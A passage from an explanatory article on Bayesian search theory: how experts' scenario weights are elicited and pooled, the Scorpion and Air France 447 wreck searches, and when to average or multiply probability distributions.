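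These accounts can all be true. Most likely, the experts supplied scenarios and argued over them, perhaps betting whisky, and Craven then chose the weights himself. He was recalling events from 46 years earlier, but he had little reason to make his method sound less remarkable than the legend. If he did choose the weights himself, they were one well-informed man's opinion of other people's ideas, and the *Scorpion* search is weak evidence for the wisdom of crowds.

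The popular version also leaves out the simulation. Averaging the positions that experts name gives a single point, which can fall between them at a place where no expert thinks the event happened, like kilometer 18 in the example on the line. Richardson's map showed the scenarios' locations separately, each with its share of the probability.

### What the map contributed

The paper measures the 260 yards from a grid cell, not from a point, so the result is less precise than it sounds. If the cell was one nautical mile square, the cell and the 260-yard strip around it cover about 1.6 square nautical miles, or 1.3% of the final search area. Landing there by luck would still be unlikely, but a good deal more likely than landing in a circle with a radius of 260 yards, which covers about 0.04% of the search area.

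The search area was small in large part because of the hydrophones, which also limited how much the weights could matter. Suppose two scenarios start from the same acoustic position and end with bell curves centered two miles apart, each with a standard deviation of three miles. Changing the weights from 60–40 to 40–60 moves the most probable point by less than half a mile. So Craven could have been wrong about the torpedo and still helped produce a good map.

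The wreck lay close to the best cell, so it is harder to explain why the search took almost five months. Poor equipment is probably part of the reason. A one-mile cell needed about 60 hours of photography, and a team that isn't sure where its camera has been can leave gaps in a cell it believes it has covered. Four years earlier, the same team had seen how this can happen at the wreck of the submarine *Thresher*. The ship guided the submersible *Trieste* to the right spot, but the submersible's crew reported seeing nothing because they were sitting on top of the hull, with their window facing out over its end.

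Brundage blames the handling of the sheet metal. He considers the value given to clues found during a search a major weakness of the analysts' tools, and writes that the team undervalued this one and "five months were wasted". That figure must be too high, since the whole search up to the discovery took less than five months. Suppose the area around the metal had a 2% chance of containing the wreck before the metal was found. If such a piece is 20 times as likely to turn up near the wreck as elsewhere, finding it raises the chance to 29% and the ship should stay. If it is only twice as likely, the chance rises to 4% and the ship can reasonably leave. Nobody had statistics on bent metal at 10,000 feet, so the analysts had to judge the factor much as Craven had judged the weights.

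The people towing the only sensors that could have found the wreck discovered it because they decided to return to an old clue. The map helped to direct months of work and turned out to be very nearly right, but no one knows how long the same ship would have taken with the acoustic position alone.

### Getting a number out of an expert

Craven's method of writing down scores is quick, but he may not have known what he meant by a score of 0.3. Decision analysts have developed ways of asking for a probability that give the number a definite meaning.

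One way to get a weight from an expert is to compare the scenario with a lottery whose odds everyone can see, like the tickets in Koopman's n-scale. The interviewer shows the expert a dial with a red sector and a spinner, and offers a choice between two imaginary tickets for the same prize. One pays if a torpedo sank the submarine, and the other pays if the spinner lands on red. If the expert prefers the torpedo ticket when 30% of the dial is red, and the dial ticket when 50% is red, the interviewer tries 40%. The weight is the red share at which the expert no longer cares which ticket to take. Because both tickets offer the same prize, how much the expert likes money or dislikes risk doesn't affect the weight.

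Betting odds are more familiar but less clean. An expert willing to stake three bottles against one that a torpedo was responsible should believe it with a probability of at least 3/4, since

3/4 × 1 bottle won − 1/4 × 3 bottles lost = 0

An even bet, such as one bottle against one, shows only whether an expert thinks the probability is above or below a half. An expert might refuse even bets on all nine scenarios, which would reveal almost nothing about the weights. So if Craven's experts did bet, he would have needed the odds as well as the names of the winners. Cautious people also ask for better odds than their beliefs justify, and proud people may accept worse odds to back their own theory.

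Some experts will put scenarios in order but won't attach numbers to them. A common way to convert a ranking into weights is to take the average of all the sets of weights that agree with it. For three scenarios this gives

first: (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 ≈ 0.61

second: (1/2 + 1/3) / 3 ≈ 0.28

third: (1/3) / 3 ≈ 0.11

The formula gives the same weights whether the expert is almost certain of the first scenario or can barely choose between the scenarios. It is a reasonable fallback when the expert has left or won't say more.

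The simplest method is to ask the expert to split 100 points among the scenarios. The weights then always sum to 1, which is convenient but can hide confusion. The analyst in the previous section gave 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 to three exclusive explanations, an inconsistency that three separate questions with the dial would have exposed. If asked to split 100 points, the same analyst would just have lowered each number. Asking for at least one weight in two ways can reveal such confusion. An interviewer can ask how likely it is that the cause lay aboard the submarine (say 0.7), and then how likely a torpedo is if it did (say 0.6). Together, these answers imply a weight of 0.42 for the torpedo. If the expert gave it 25 points out of 100, at least one of the answers needs another look.

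### Causes that are missing from the list

All these methods start from a list, and people are bad at noticing what a list leaves out. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this in *Fault Trees* (1978), using reasons why a car won't start. One group saw six named categories of failure, including the battery, the fuel system and vandalism, plus "all other problems". They estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each. Other groups saw the list without three of the named categories, and should have counted all the failures from those three under "all other problems".

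| List | Share that "all other problems" should have had | Share people gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Full list | – | 8% |
| Without the starting system, ignition and vandalism | 47% | 14% |
| Without the battery, fuel system and other engine faults | 61% | 23% |

The middle column is the sum of what the first group gave to the missing categories and to "all other problems". People who saw a shortened list gave more to "all other problems", but only about a third of what they should have. They spread the rest over the causes they could see. Car mechanics were also insensitive to the omissions.

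The participants may have assumed that whoever wrote the list had included the main causes, which is usually sensible. But an analyst weighing scenarios for a lost ship has often written the list personally, and so doesn't have that reason to trust it.

An analyst who gives the catch-all scenario 5% should suspect that the number is too low. The analyst can ask someone who hasn't seen the list to write down possible causes, then check how many of those causes the list covers. This is more useful than tripling the 5%, because the size of the error depends on how much the list leaves out. An analyst with records of old cases can also count how often the truth was something nobody had listed at the start. If that happened in two of ten similar searches, the analyst needs a good reason to give the catch-all only 5%.

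### The pull toward equal shares

The way an analyst divides the scenarios also affects the weights people give them. Fischhoff and his colleagues found that people gave a cause more total weight when the list split it into two entries. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen suggested that such effects occur because people start by giving every item on the list the same probability and then adjust too little for what they believe.

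Five studies compared people's probability judgments on the same question when the possibilities were divided in different ways. People tended toward giving each possibility they were shown an equal probability, whether the possibilities were separate events or ranges of a quantity. The effect was smaller when people knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

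The size of the problem is easy to see with a simple model. If s is the strength of the pull, then

stated weight = s × (entries for the cause / all entries) + (1 − s) × believed weight

Suppose an expert believes the probability of a torpedo accident is 0.4 but moves only halfway from equal shares toward that belief, so s is 0.5. The table shows the probabilities the expert would give for three lists of scenarios.

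| List | Equal share for the torpedo | Total weight stated |
|---|---|---|
| "Torpedo" and "anything else" | 1/2 | 45% |
| Torpedo and eight other causes | 1/9 | 26% |
| Three kinds of torpedo accident and eight other causes | 3/11 | 34% |

The expert's opinion is the same in every row. In a real search, the number of entries often reflects how much someone has written about a theory.

This pull toward equal shares can't fully explain the results with the cars. Each shortened list had four entries, so equal shares would have given "all other problems" 25%. The pull alone should have moved people's answers from 47% to somewhere between 47% and 25%, but they said 14%, so they must also have failed to think of the missing causes. The two errors can therefore work in opposite directions on a catch-all. If someone believes the catch-all deserves 2% on a list with nine named scenarios, the pull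 would raise their answer toward 10%, but the 2% is already too low because they haven't thought of some scenarios.

The best way to keep the list of scenarios from distorting the weights is to group the scenarios by where they place the object, and to ask for the weight of each location before splitting it among the scenarios that lead there. For the *William Rockefeller*, that means first asking how likely it is that the tanker sank before midnight rather than the next morning. The analyst can also ask two people, or the same person on different days, to weight two different lists. If a torpedo gets 45% on a short list and 26% on a long one, the gap gives a rough idea of how much the choice of list affects the weights.

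### Putting several people's weights together

Most teams ask several planners for weights, because one may know something another doesn't. The obvious way to combine the weights is to average them. If the planners all accept the same scenario distributions, this gives the same map as averaging their maps. The section on averaging and multiplying covers whether averaging is the right operation.

Averaging people's weights can cancel errors that differ from person to person, but not errors they all share. If ten planners all look at a list that omits the true cause, they will probably give the catch-all scenario too little weight, so their average will also be too low.

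Averaging can also hide information. Suppose Maydew had given Simo's sighting a probability of 0.8 and Guest had given it 0.1. The average of 0.45 would have matched neither opinion, and Guest still wouldn't have known what Maydew had learned from the swinging parachute. Discussion works better because people can exchange facts and drop mistakes, but a meeting run by an admiral may converge on the admiral's view. A sensible compromise is for everyone to write down weights privately, discuss the reasons for the largest differences, and then write down new weights privately.

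Land searchers use a version of private voting called the Mattson method, after Robert Mattson, who proposed it in the 1970s. The planners divide the map into regions and add one more, the "rest of the world", for everywhere off the map. Each planner then works alone and splits 100% among the regions, and the leader averages the answers. Nobody may enter a zero because, by Cromwell's rule, no later evidence could raise it.

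| Region | Planner 1 | Planner 2 | Planner 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 50% | 20% | 35% | 35% |
| River | 30% | 60% | 25% | 38% |
| Forest | 15% | 10% | 30% | 18% |
| Rest of the world | 5% | 10% | 10% | 8% |

The river ranks first by a small margin, even though two of the three planners prefer somewhere else. Before sending everyone there, the leader should ask Planner 2 what the 60% is based on. It might come from a phone call the others haven't heard about, or from a misread map.

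The method is fast and needs no computer, which matters when someone may be dying of cold. Its main weakness is that each planner imagines the scenarios, weighs them and works out the locations mentally, then votes on places without recording why. If a witness later says that the hiker never meant to go near the river, the team has to vote again because it can't lower the weight of one scenario and recalculate.

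### Weighting experts by their record

The Mattson method treats all planners as equally good. In the late 1980s, Roger Cooke, an American mathematician based in the Netherlands, developed a method that gives more weight to people who have shown they can judge their own uncertainty. Before turning to the real problem, the analyst asks each expert questions from their field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. Each question asks for a quantity, such as the speed of a current on a certain day, and the expert gives a middle value and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time.

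Each expert earns one score for accuracy and another for precision, which rewards narrow ranges. Over 20 questions, about one true value should fall below the expert's range, nine between its bottom and the middle value, nine between the middle value and its top, and one above it. The accuracy score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. An expert whose results match this pattern exactly scores 1, while one with five true values in each of the four parts, and therefore ten outside the ranges, scores about 0.00014. The analyst multiplies the two scores, drops experts whose accuracy falls below a threshold, and rescales the remaining experts' results into weights.

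In this example, if the two experts were equally precise, the first would get about 7,000 times the weight of the second. A panel of ten can easily end up depending on one or two people, which is risky unless the test questions measure the right skill.

Clemen pointed out in 2008 that early tests of the method often used the same questions to set the weights and to judge them, which favors any method that learns from those questions. Abigail Colson and Cooke answered this in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), using 33 professional studies. When they scored the combinations on the questions that had set the weights, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of the 33 studies. When they set the weights with 80% of the questions and scored the combinations on the rest, performance weighting still won in 26. If the two methods were equally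 good, a result at least that lopsided would happen about one time in a thousand.

*Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting* (2021), a later and larger comparison by Cooke, Deniz Marti and Thomas Mazzuchi, covers about 530 experts and 580 test questions. To test whether luck could explain the differences in scores, the researchers randomly reassigned the answers to each question among the experts on the same panel. The real differences between experts were far too large to be due to luck. Cooke took part in both tests of his own method, but the finding that some experts are consistently better calibrated than others is hard to dismiss.

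The method suits some parts of a search better than others. An oceanographer can answer 20 questions about currents and wind, and the answers give some indication of how far to trust that person's range for the current on the day of the loss. It is much less clear which 20 questions would test someone's judgment of whether a torpedo or a battery sank the *Scorpion*. Few submarine losses have a known cause, and most specialists already know what happened in those. An analyst could give experts the original evidence from old shipwrecks, with the names removed, and ask them to assign weights to the scenarios before revealing where each wreck lay. Until someone builds such a collection, performance scores can improve the scenario distributions more readily than the weights. For the weights, most teams can probably do no better than to count the experts equally and have them argue through their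 differences.

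## The search for Air France 447, from evidence to map

The analysts who mapped the likely position of Air France Flight 447 chose their scenario weights by discussion, as most teams do. They were unusual in publishing nearly every number they used, so readers can follow the calculation from the evidence to the final map and check parts of it.

The Airbus A330 disappeared in stormy weather early on 1 June 2009, on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. It transmitted its GPS position every ten minutes, and sent the last one, 2.98° north and 30.59° west, at 02:10:34 UTC. Maintenance messages continued until 02:14:26, but the next one, due within a minute, did not arrive. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded that the aircraft had stayed in the air for at most 280 seconds after the last known position.

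At cruising speed an A330 covers about 37 nautical miles in that time. BEA's *Sea Search Operations* (2012) rounds the flight up to five minutes, which gives a circle of radius 40 nautical miles, covering about 17,000 square kilometers. Stone and colleagues treated it as certain that the wreck lay inside this circle. A hard boundary can exclude the true location, but this one was based on the aircraft's speed and the elapsed time, and it included a small margin.

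### Four searches that found nothing

Aircraft and ships began looking for survivors on the day of the crash. They found the first bodies and debris on 6 June, 38 nautical miles north of the last known position.

From 10 June to 10 July, two tugs towed hydrophones deep underwater to listen for the locator beacons on the two flight recorders. The manufacturer expected the beacons to transmit for about 40 days. In August the research ship *Pourquoi Pas?* towed a sonar over 1,230 square kilometers south of the last known position, a fairly flat area that the tugs hadn't had time to cover.

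The BEA then asked a group of oceanographers to work out from the drifting bodies and debris where the aircraft had hit the water. They recommended searching a rectangle of about 3,000 square kilometers north and west of the last known position, and gave it a 95% chance of containing the wreck. In April and May 2010, two ships searched the rectangle and its surroundings with sonar, covering about 6,300 square kilometers. In May, one ship interrupted this work for several days to search another area, because the French Navy thought it had found beacon signals in submarine recordings from the previous summer. That area was 40 nautical miles from the wreck.

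In July 2010 the BEA asked Stone's company, Metron, to combine all the evidence, including the failed searches, into a probability map.

### Three distributions for the crash

The prior was a mixture of three distributions. The first, with a weight of 0.35, spread the probability evenly over the circle. Its only assumption about what had happened to the aircraft was that it could not have flown farther than 40 miles, so it worked much like a catch-all scenario.

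The analysts assigned another 0.35 of the probability to a distribution based on nine earlier accidents in which airliners had lost control at cruising altitude. Russian investigators and the BEA had adjusted the distance between the start of each emergency and the crash to the altitude of Flight 447, and all nine distances were within 20 nautical miles. The analysts modeled them with a circular normal distribution around the last known position, with a standard deviation of 8 nautical miles in each direction.

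The even spread puts 6% of its probability within ten miles of the last known position, while the normal distribution puts 54% there. An equal mixture puts 30% there. Including the even spread also guards against reading too much into nine accidents. If a tenth were similar to the others, it would have a one-in-ten chance of ending farther out than any of them, but the normal distribution leaves only 4% beyond 20 miles. The equal mixture leaves 40% there, well above one in ten.

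The remaining 0.30 went to a distribution that the analysts obtained by drifting the recovered bodies backward.

### Drifting the bodies backward

For each day from 6 to 10 June, the analysts drew polygons around the places where ships had recovered bodies. They scattered 16,000 particles evenly in each polygon and moved every particle backward in hourly steps to the moment of the crash. They excluded aircraft debris because they had no good model of how wind moved it.

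For bodies they had a leeway formula, which other researchers had fitted to experiments with a floating manikin. With a wind of W meters per second, a body moves on average

downwind: 1.17W + 10.2 centimeters per second

crosswind: 0.04W + 3.9 centimeters per second

In a wind of 5 meters per second, a body drifts downwind at about 0.3 knots. Over five days it would travel 37 nautical miles, nearly the radius of the circle, even without any current. Nobody can predict which side of the wind direction a body will drift toward, so the simulation switched sides at random times.

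The simulation also added random errors to the estimated winds and currents. The errors in the current had a standard deviation of 0.22 knots in each direction, and half of each hour's error carried over to the next hour. In a uniform current, these errors would scatter the particles by only about 4 nautical miles in each direction over five days. The simulated cloud of particles spread far beyond the 40-mile circle, presumably because the particles started far apart and passed through different currents.

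Even this wide cloud didn't include uncertainty about the average currents. It relied on a single estimate of them, and Stone (2014), in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, says that other estimates were also reasonable. The crash site lies near the equator, where currents are complex, and few instruments had been measuring them. Early drift calculations by several agencies, which the BEA collected in June 2009, had disagreed by about 100 kilometers. The analysts accounted for this uncertainty by giving the drift distribution less weight, though they could have run several current estimates as separate scenarios.

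They gave this scenario a weight of 0.30, only slightly below the one-third it would have had in an equal split, although Stone describes their confidence in it as low. The three weights look like the result of the tendency to weight scenarios equally, though they don't prove that this tendency affected the choice.

The analysts also cut off the drift distribution at the edge of the circle and rescaled what was left, so the drift scenario kept its full weight of 0.30 however little of the distribution had fallen inside. Suppose only 40% of the drifted particles had ended up inside the circle. If the analysts had chosen the weights before considering the circle, Bayes' rule would have reduced 0.30 to 0.12, and rescaling would have given the drift scenario 15% of the prior.

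### How each failure changed the map

The analysts drew 75,000 equally weighted particles from the prior, assuming that the aircraft had sunk straight down. After each failed search, they updated the weight wₙ of particle n to

new wₙ = (1 − d(n)) × wₙ / Σ (1 − d(m)) × wₘ

where d(n) is the probability that the search would have found the wreck at particle n's position, and the sum runs over all particles m.

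For the surface search, the analysts simulated each particle's drift over six days and compared its path with the routes of the aircraft and ships. They assumed that the galley, a large piece of floating debris, was as easy to see as a four-person life raft, for which the Coast Guard has detection tables. They then calculated the probability q(n) that every aircraft and ship would have missed each particle.

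The results made it seem unlikely that searchers would have found nothing for almost six days. The analysts therefore allowed for the search having been ineffective for some unknown reason, with probability 0.7, and set

1 − d(n) = 0.7 + 0.3 × q(n)

Before rescaling, a place the aircraft had covered well (q = 0.1) kept 73% of its weight, compared with 10% without the allowance.

The 0.7 raises a problem of timing. The analysts chose it because the search had failed, but the formula needs the probability they would have given before they knew that. Suppose they would have given an ineffective search a 20% chance beforehand, and an effective search would have failed 10% of the time. The failure itself then raises the chance that the search was ineffective to

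0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.71

If 0.7 was a judgment of this kind, using it in the formula counts the failure twice and gives the search too little weight.

*Search Analysis for the Underwater Wreckage of Air France Flight 447*, an earlier conference paper by Stone, Keller and colleagues, describes this step differently. The analysts fully updated the map for the surface search, then mixed 30% of the result with 70% of the map based on flight dynamics alone. Fixed shares are appropriate for a judgment made after the failure. But this version also reduced the drift distribution's share of the map from 30% to about 9%, even before the search's effect was counted. The analysts justified the reduction by noting that the surface-search calculation depended on the same doubtful currents.

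### The beacons

The detection probability for the beacon search had to cover two ways of failing, because the hydrophones might have missed a working beacon, or both beacons might have been destroyed in the crash. The analysts estimated that hydrophones within 1,730 meters, measured horizontally, had a 0.9 chance of detecting a working beacon. They used 0.9 as an upper limit for every sensor, because estimates from manufacturers and operators tend to be optimistic. They also gave each beacon a 0.8 chance of surviving the crash. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the probability of detecting at least one was

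both working: 0.8² × (1 − 0.1²) ≈ 0.63

one working: 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.9 ≈ 0.29

total: 0.92

If the beacons were mounted so close together that they survived or failed as a pair, the probability was 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The analysts thought this more likely and gave it three times the weight:

0.25 × 0.92 + 0.75 × 0.72 = 0.77

So a place within range of the tugs' hydrophones kept 23% of its weight. The calculation is slightly inconsistent because it gives two working beacons a 99% chance of detection if each survived independently, but only 90% if they survived or failed together. Using 99% in both cases would raise the overall chance of detection from 77% to 82%.

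For the sonar searches of 2009 and 2010, the analysts used a detection probability of 0.9, so a searched place kept a tenth of its weight. They considered this conservative because the 2009 sonar had picked up objects as small as oil drums. The conference paper uses lower figures for parts of the area searched in 2010, down to 0.1 on ridges that sonar could not cover well.

The conference paper also gives the probability that the underwater searches would have found the wreck by the end of each stage. It was 41% after the beacon search, 45% after the three weeks of sonar search in 2009 and 58% after the 2010 search.

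### Two maps

The map from these steps, which this article calls the standard map because it has no published name, allowed for both working and dead beacons. Stone (2011), in *In Search of Air France Flight 447*, says that data from past crashes showed the beacons to be highly reliable and that there was very little chance that both would fail. The analysts still doubted the beacons and were uneasy about the standard map, so they made another that assumed both beacons were dead and therefore ignored the beacon search.

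The table shows how the prior probability of a place changes on each map when the surface search is left out. Each divisor is the probability that all the underwater searches would fail, which is 0.42 on the standard map and 0.71 on the map that assumes the beacons were dead.

| Place on the seabed | Standard map | Dead-beacon map |
|---|---|---|
| Not searched | 1 / 0.42 = 2.4 times the prior | 1 / 0.71 = 1.4 times |
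| Beacon search only | 0.23 / 0.42 = 0.55 times | 1.4 times |
| Sonar only | 0.1 / 0.42 = 0.24 times | 0.1 / 0.71 = 0.14 times |
| Beacon search and sonar | 0.023 / 0.42 = 0.05 times | 0.14 times |

The wreck was in an area that only the beacon search had covered. The standard map cut that area's probability almost in half, while the dead-beacon map raised it by about 40%.

Published accounts disagree about which map the BEA used. The 2014 paper says it was the standard map. In a 2015 talk, Colleen Keller, who worked on the analysis with Stone, said the BEA chose the dead-beacon map and searched near the last known position. Her account fits the evidence better, because the BEA's report prints the dead-beacon map and describes a plan to search every part of the circle that sonar had not covered, starting from the center.

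The new search began on 25 March 2011 with three underwater vehicles. On 2 April, sonar data from their eighteenth mission showed a patch of debris about 600 meters long, and photographs confirmed the find the next day. The wreck lay 3,900 meters deep, about 6.5 nautical miles north-northeast of the last known position.

The beacons were probably not working. The remotely operated vehicle that raised the two flight recorders never found the flight data recorder's beacon. Stone and colleagues report that the other beacon gave no signal when the BEA connected it to a charged battery, and conclude that the crash had damaged both. The BEA is more cautious, saying that the recovered beacon's signal was "not nominal" with a new battery and that a test after two years in the sea could not show how the beacon had worked in June 2009. No one can check whether the hydrophones picked up a faint signal,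 because the tugs did not record the raw sound.

### What the analysts would have changed

Stone and colleagues later wrote that they should have made one joint distribution over the wreck's position and the state of the beacons, instead of two maps. Each particle would then have had a position and a label for whether the beacons worked, and a failed beacon search would have updated the probabilities of both.

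Their published figures are enough to estimate what they would have learned. Before the search, they gave both beacons failing a probability of 0.25 × 0.04 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.16. After all the underwater searches had failed, Bayes' rule gives

0.16 × 0.71 / 0.42 ≈ 0.27

The standard map was therefore a weighted average, with about 27% from the dead-beacon map and 73% from a map that assumed at least one working beacon. Relying on the dead-beacon map alone meant treating a 27% possibility as certain. The choice turned out well, but it rested on doubts that the analysts had not fully included in their probabilities. If they thought dead beacons were more likely than their numbers implied, they should have raised the 0.16 and recomputed the standard map.

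A joint distribution might also have corrected the standard map. The tugs' hydrophones passed the wreck twice, on 22 and 23 June, and the BEA's estimates of depth and distance put both passes within 1,730 meters of it horizontally. As the paper describes the calculation, each pass multiplied a particle's weight by 0.23, so two passes would have left only 5%. But a beacon that was dead on the first pass would also be dead on the second. If the state of the beacons is held fixed, two passes leave about 17%, nearly all of it from the possibility that both were dead. In a later talk, Stone applied the factor only once to the whole searched area, so the analysts may not have made this error.

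They also corrected their use of the drift evidence. They had averaged the drift distribution with the other two, but later concluded that they should have combined the even spread and the accident distribution in equal parts, then multiplied the result by the drift evidence, treated as a likelihood. Averaging treated the drift of the bodies as a rival account of the crash, when it was evidence for weighing the other accounts. As a result, a place that the drift evidence almost ruled out still kept 70% of the probability it had from flight dynamics, whereas multiplying would have left it with almost none.

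### Welsh's objections

In *Discussion*, the statistician A. H. Welsh (2014) admires the analysis but questions how much credit the method deserves. He doubts that the crash's uniqueness made Bayesian analysis necessary, since repetitions of a common event are also hypothetical and the analysts had found nine accidents similar enough to use. Stone replied that having those data did not remove the need for subjective probabilities. Both points can be right, because the nine accidents supplied a distribution, but no count of past accidents could determine whether that distribution deserved a weight of 0.35 or 0.6.

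Welsh also pointed out that a Bayesian analysis reflects only the uncertainties that analysts put into it. He asked whether this one had accounted for doubt about the scenario weights and about α, the number that sets how quickly errors in wind and current fade. Stone didn't answer this directly in his reply. Leaving out doubt about the weights does little harm, because an analyst torn equally between 0.2 and 0.4 for the drift scenario gets the same prior as one who chooses 0.3. Leaving out doubt about α matters more. If four-fifths of each hour's error in the current had carried over to the next hour, rather than half, the scatter from those errors after five days would have been about 7 nautical miles instead of 4.

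Welsh's strongest point was that the searchers would have missed the wreck, whatever formula they used, if they had believed that the beacon search had cleared the center of the circle. He concluded that the credit belonged to the users rather than the tool. Stone answered that Coast Guard officers who are not experts in Bayesian analysis use SAROPS every day. This shows that trained officers can run routine searches with the method, but it doesn't settle who deserves the credit in this case, because the analysts made the more accurate map by distrusting the result of their own calculation.

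### Did the 2010 plan cost a year?

Stone and colleagues say that failing to use a Bayesian approach in 2010 delayed the discovery by up to a year. The 2010 sonar search began on 2 April 2010, exactly a year before sonar found the wreck, so a better plan could have saved at most a year. The evidence supports a good part of the claim, though Metron had an obvious interest in it.

The oceanographers' rectangle was much too small given the uncertainty in their estimates. *Search of the AF447 wreckage area*, by Ollitrault, Bentamy and colleagues, explains that they combined the models that best matched the tracks of drifting buoys. However, on the first two days after the crash, the buoys were at least 100 kilometers from the last known position. After five days, the models' positions were off by 35 to 100 kilometers, and a calculation directly from the buoy data was off by about 25. If errors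 of 25 kilometers follow a circular bell curve, an area with a 95% chance of containing the wreck must cover about 5,900 square kilometers, almost twice the size of the rectangle.

Welsh asked whether a Bayesian analysis of the same drift evidence would have given a different answer. Stone replied that Metron's drift distribution was such an analysis, and that the rectangle lay in a part of it with very low probability. He also said he would have hesitated to plan a search from drift alone.

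The planners also had a study of past accidents, which Russian investigators had presented in October 2009, almost six months before the ships sailed. They could have combined it with the even spread and cut the weight of the places covered by the beacon search to 23% of its previous value. Even without drift, this would still have made the wreck's position more than twice as probable as an unsearched spot near the edge of the circle. The places ranked above it would have covered at most 3,100 square kilometers, about half the area searched in 2010, so the ships would probably have found the wreck that spring.

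This depends on handling the beacons correctly. If the planner had multiplied the probability there by 0.23 for each of the two passes, the wreck's position would have ranked below every unsearched spot in the circle, and a Bayesian plan could also have missed the wreck.

By the end of 2010, other people were considering the area near the center without Metron's map. In November, two months before Metron's report, Ollitrault used a new drift analysis to propose searching the unexplored part of a 20-mile circle around the last known position. The BEA had its own plan for the roughly 10,000 square kilometers that sonar had not covered. Its director described the plan in a note, which TW 843 (2011) copied to an aviation forum in *Undersea search operations to find the wreckage of the A 330*. According to the note, the BEA had once expected a sonar search of the whole circle to take at least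 six months. At that pace, searching the remaining area would have taken about three and a half months, and a search in random order would on average have found the wreck in half that time. The vehicles started near the center and found it in just over a week.

A much simpler plan would have done even better in 2010. A ship that started at the last known position and spiraled outward would have reached the wreck after searching about 460 square kilometers, less than a tenth of the area the ships covered that spring.

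## When to average distributions and when to multiply them

When only one of several accounts can be true, the rule is to average their distributions. When a piece of evidence bears on all the accounts, the rule is to multiply the map by the likelihood of that evidence and rescale. The mistake with the drift evidence in the search for Air France 447 broke this rule.

Averaging in a piece of evidence wastes it, and it can do harm even when the evidence is worthless. Suppose a map of 100 cells gives one cell 20%, and a witness then makes a report that would have been equally probable wherever the object lay. Multiplying every cell by the same number and rescaling leaves the map as it was, which is correct. An analyst who enters the report as a scenario with a weight of 0.3 spreads 30% of the probability evenly over the map, and the cell drops to

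0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 1% = 14.3%

Analysts often need both operations to combine witness reports. If two reports are both right, the analyst should multiply their distributions, but if one is wrong, the analyst should ignore it. Nobody knows which is the case, so the analyst has to average over the possibilities.

### Two reports on a line

Suppose an object lies somewhere between kilometer 0 and kilometer 100, and at first every kilometer is equally probable. One report puts the object at kilometer 10 and another at kilometer 16, each with a standard deviation of 2 km. Each report has a 0.7 chance of being right, independently of the other. A wrong report is equally likely to name any point on the line, so it carries no information about where the object is.

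Two reports that each have a 0.7 probability of being right give four scenarios. Before the analyst compares the reports, the scenario weights are 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 for both being right, 0.21 for only the first, 0.21 for only the second and 0.09 for neither.

The 6 km gap between the reports is evidence about which scenario is true. If both reports are right, the gap follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of √(2² + 2²) = 2.83 km, which has a density of 0.0149 per kilometer at 6 km. If either is wrong, the density is 0.01 per kilometer, because a wrong report could be anywhere along the 100 km. The gap is therefore 1.49 times as probable if both reports are right than if either is wrong. Multiplying the 0.49 weight for both being right by 1.49 and rescaling all the weights to sum to 1 gives the final weights.

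| Scenario | Weight before | Weight after | Where the object would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.49 | 0.59 | Around 13, standard deviation 1.4 |
| Only the first right | 0.21 | 0.17 | Around 10, standard deviation 2 |
| Only the second right | 0.21 | 0.17 | Around 16, standard deviation 2 |
| Neither right | 0.09 | 0.07 | Anywhere on the line |

The distribution in the first row comes from multiplying the two bell curves. The map is the average of all four rows, using their weights after the comparison.

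If the second report had put the event at kilometer 30, the two reports could hardly both be right, since a gap of 20 km is seven standard deviations. The next table shows how the weights change with the location in the second report.

| Second report | Both right | Only first | Only second | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 16 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
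| 30 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.18 |

The chance that the first report is right starts at 70%. It rises to 96% if the second report agrees exactly and falls to 41% if it names kilometer 30, even though the analyst has learned nothing else about the first witness. An analyst who weights each witness separately and never revises the weights can therefore be badly wrong. The table below shows how much probability different methods give to the two-kilometer strip midway between the reports.

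| Method | Reports at 10 and 16 | Reports at 10 and 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Average the two reports equally | 14% | Almost 0 |
| Multiply the two reports | 52% | 52% |
| Four scenarios with the weights from before the comparison | 31% | 26% |
| Four scenarios with the weights from after it | 35% | 0.4% |

Multiplying without allowing for error is the most dangerous method here. When the reports are 20 km apart, it puts more than half the probability in a strip that both nearly rule out.

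The result also depends on what a wrong report would look like. If the line were 1,000 km long, a wrong report would rarely land within 6 km of a right one by chance, and the weight of "both right" would be 0.93 instead of 0.59. If the second witness had read the first report in a newspaper, however, the two would agree whether or not they were true, so the analyst should count them as one report.

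### Pooling experts' maps

The same choice arises when several experts each produce a map. Linear pooling averages the maps, and logarithmic pooling multiplies them after raising each to the power of its weight:

linear: P(x) = w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x)

logarithmic: P(x) = C × p₁(x)^w₁ × p₂(x)^w₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the experts' probabilities for cell x, the weights sum to 1, and C rescales the result. Logarithmic pooling gets its name because it averages the logarithms of the probabilities.

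Linear pooling preserves totals that the experts agree on. Suppose two planners give regions A and B 50% each. The first gives the north of A 40% and the south 10%, and the second does the reverse. Equal linear weights give 25% to each half of A, so A keeps its 50%. Equal logarithmic weights give each half 22%, and A drops to 44%, even though neither planner thinks it is less likely than B. If the planners had never divided A, logarithmic pooling would have left it at 50%, so its result depends on how the map is divided.

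Logarithmic pooling has the advantage when new evidence arrives, because analysts who update on the same evidence get the same result whether they pool their maps before or after updating. In an earlier example, one analyst gave cell A a probability of 0.8 and another gave it 0.3, with the rest in B. Suppose a search of A with a detection probability of 0.75 finds nothing. With equal logarithmic weights, A ends up at 25% in either order. With equal linear weights, A ends up at 23% if they pool first and 30% if they update first.

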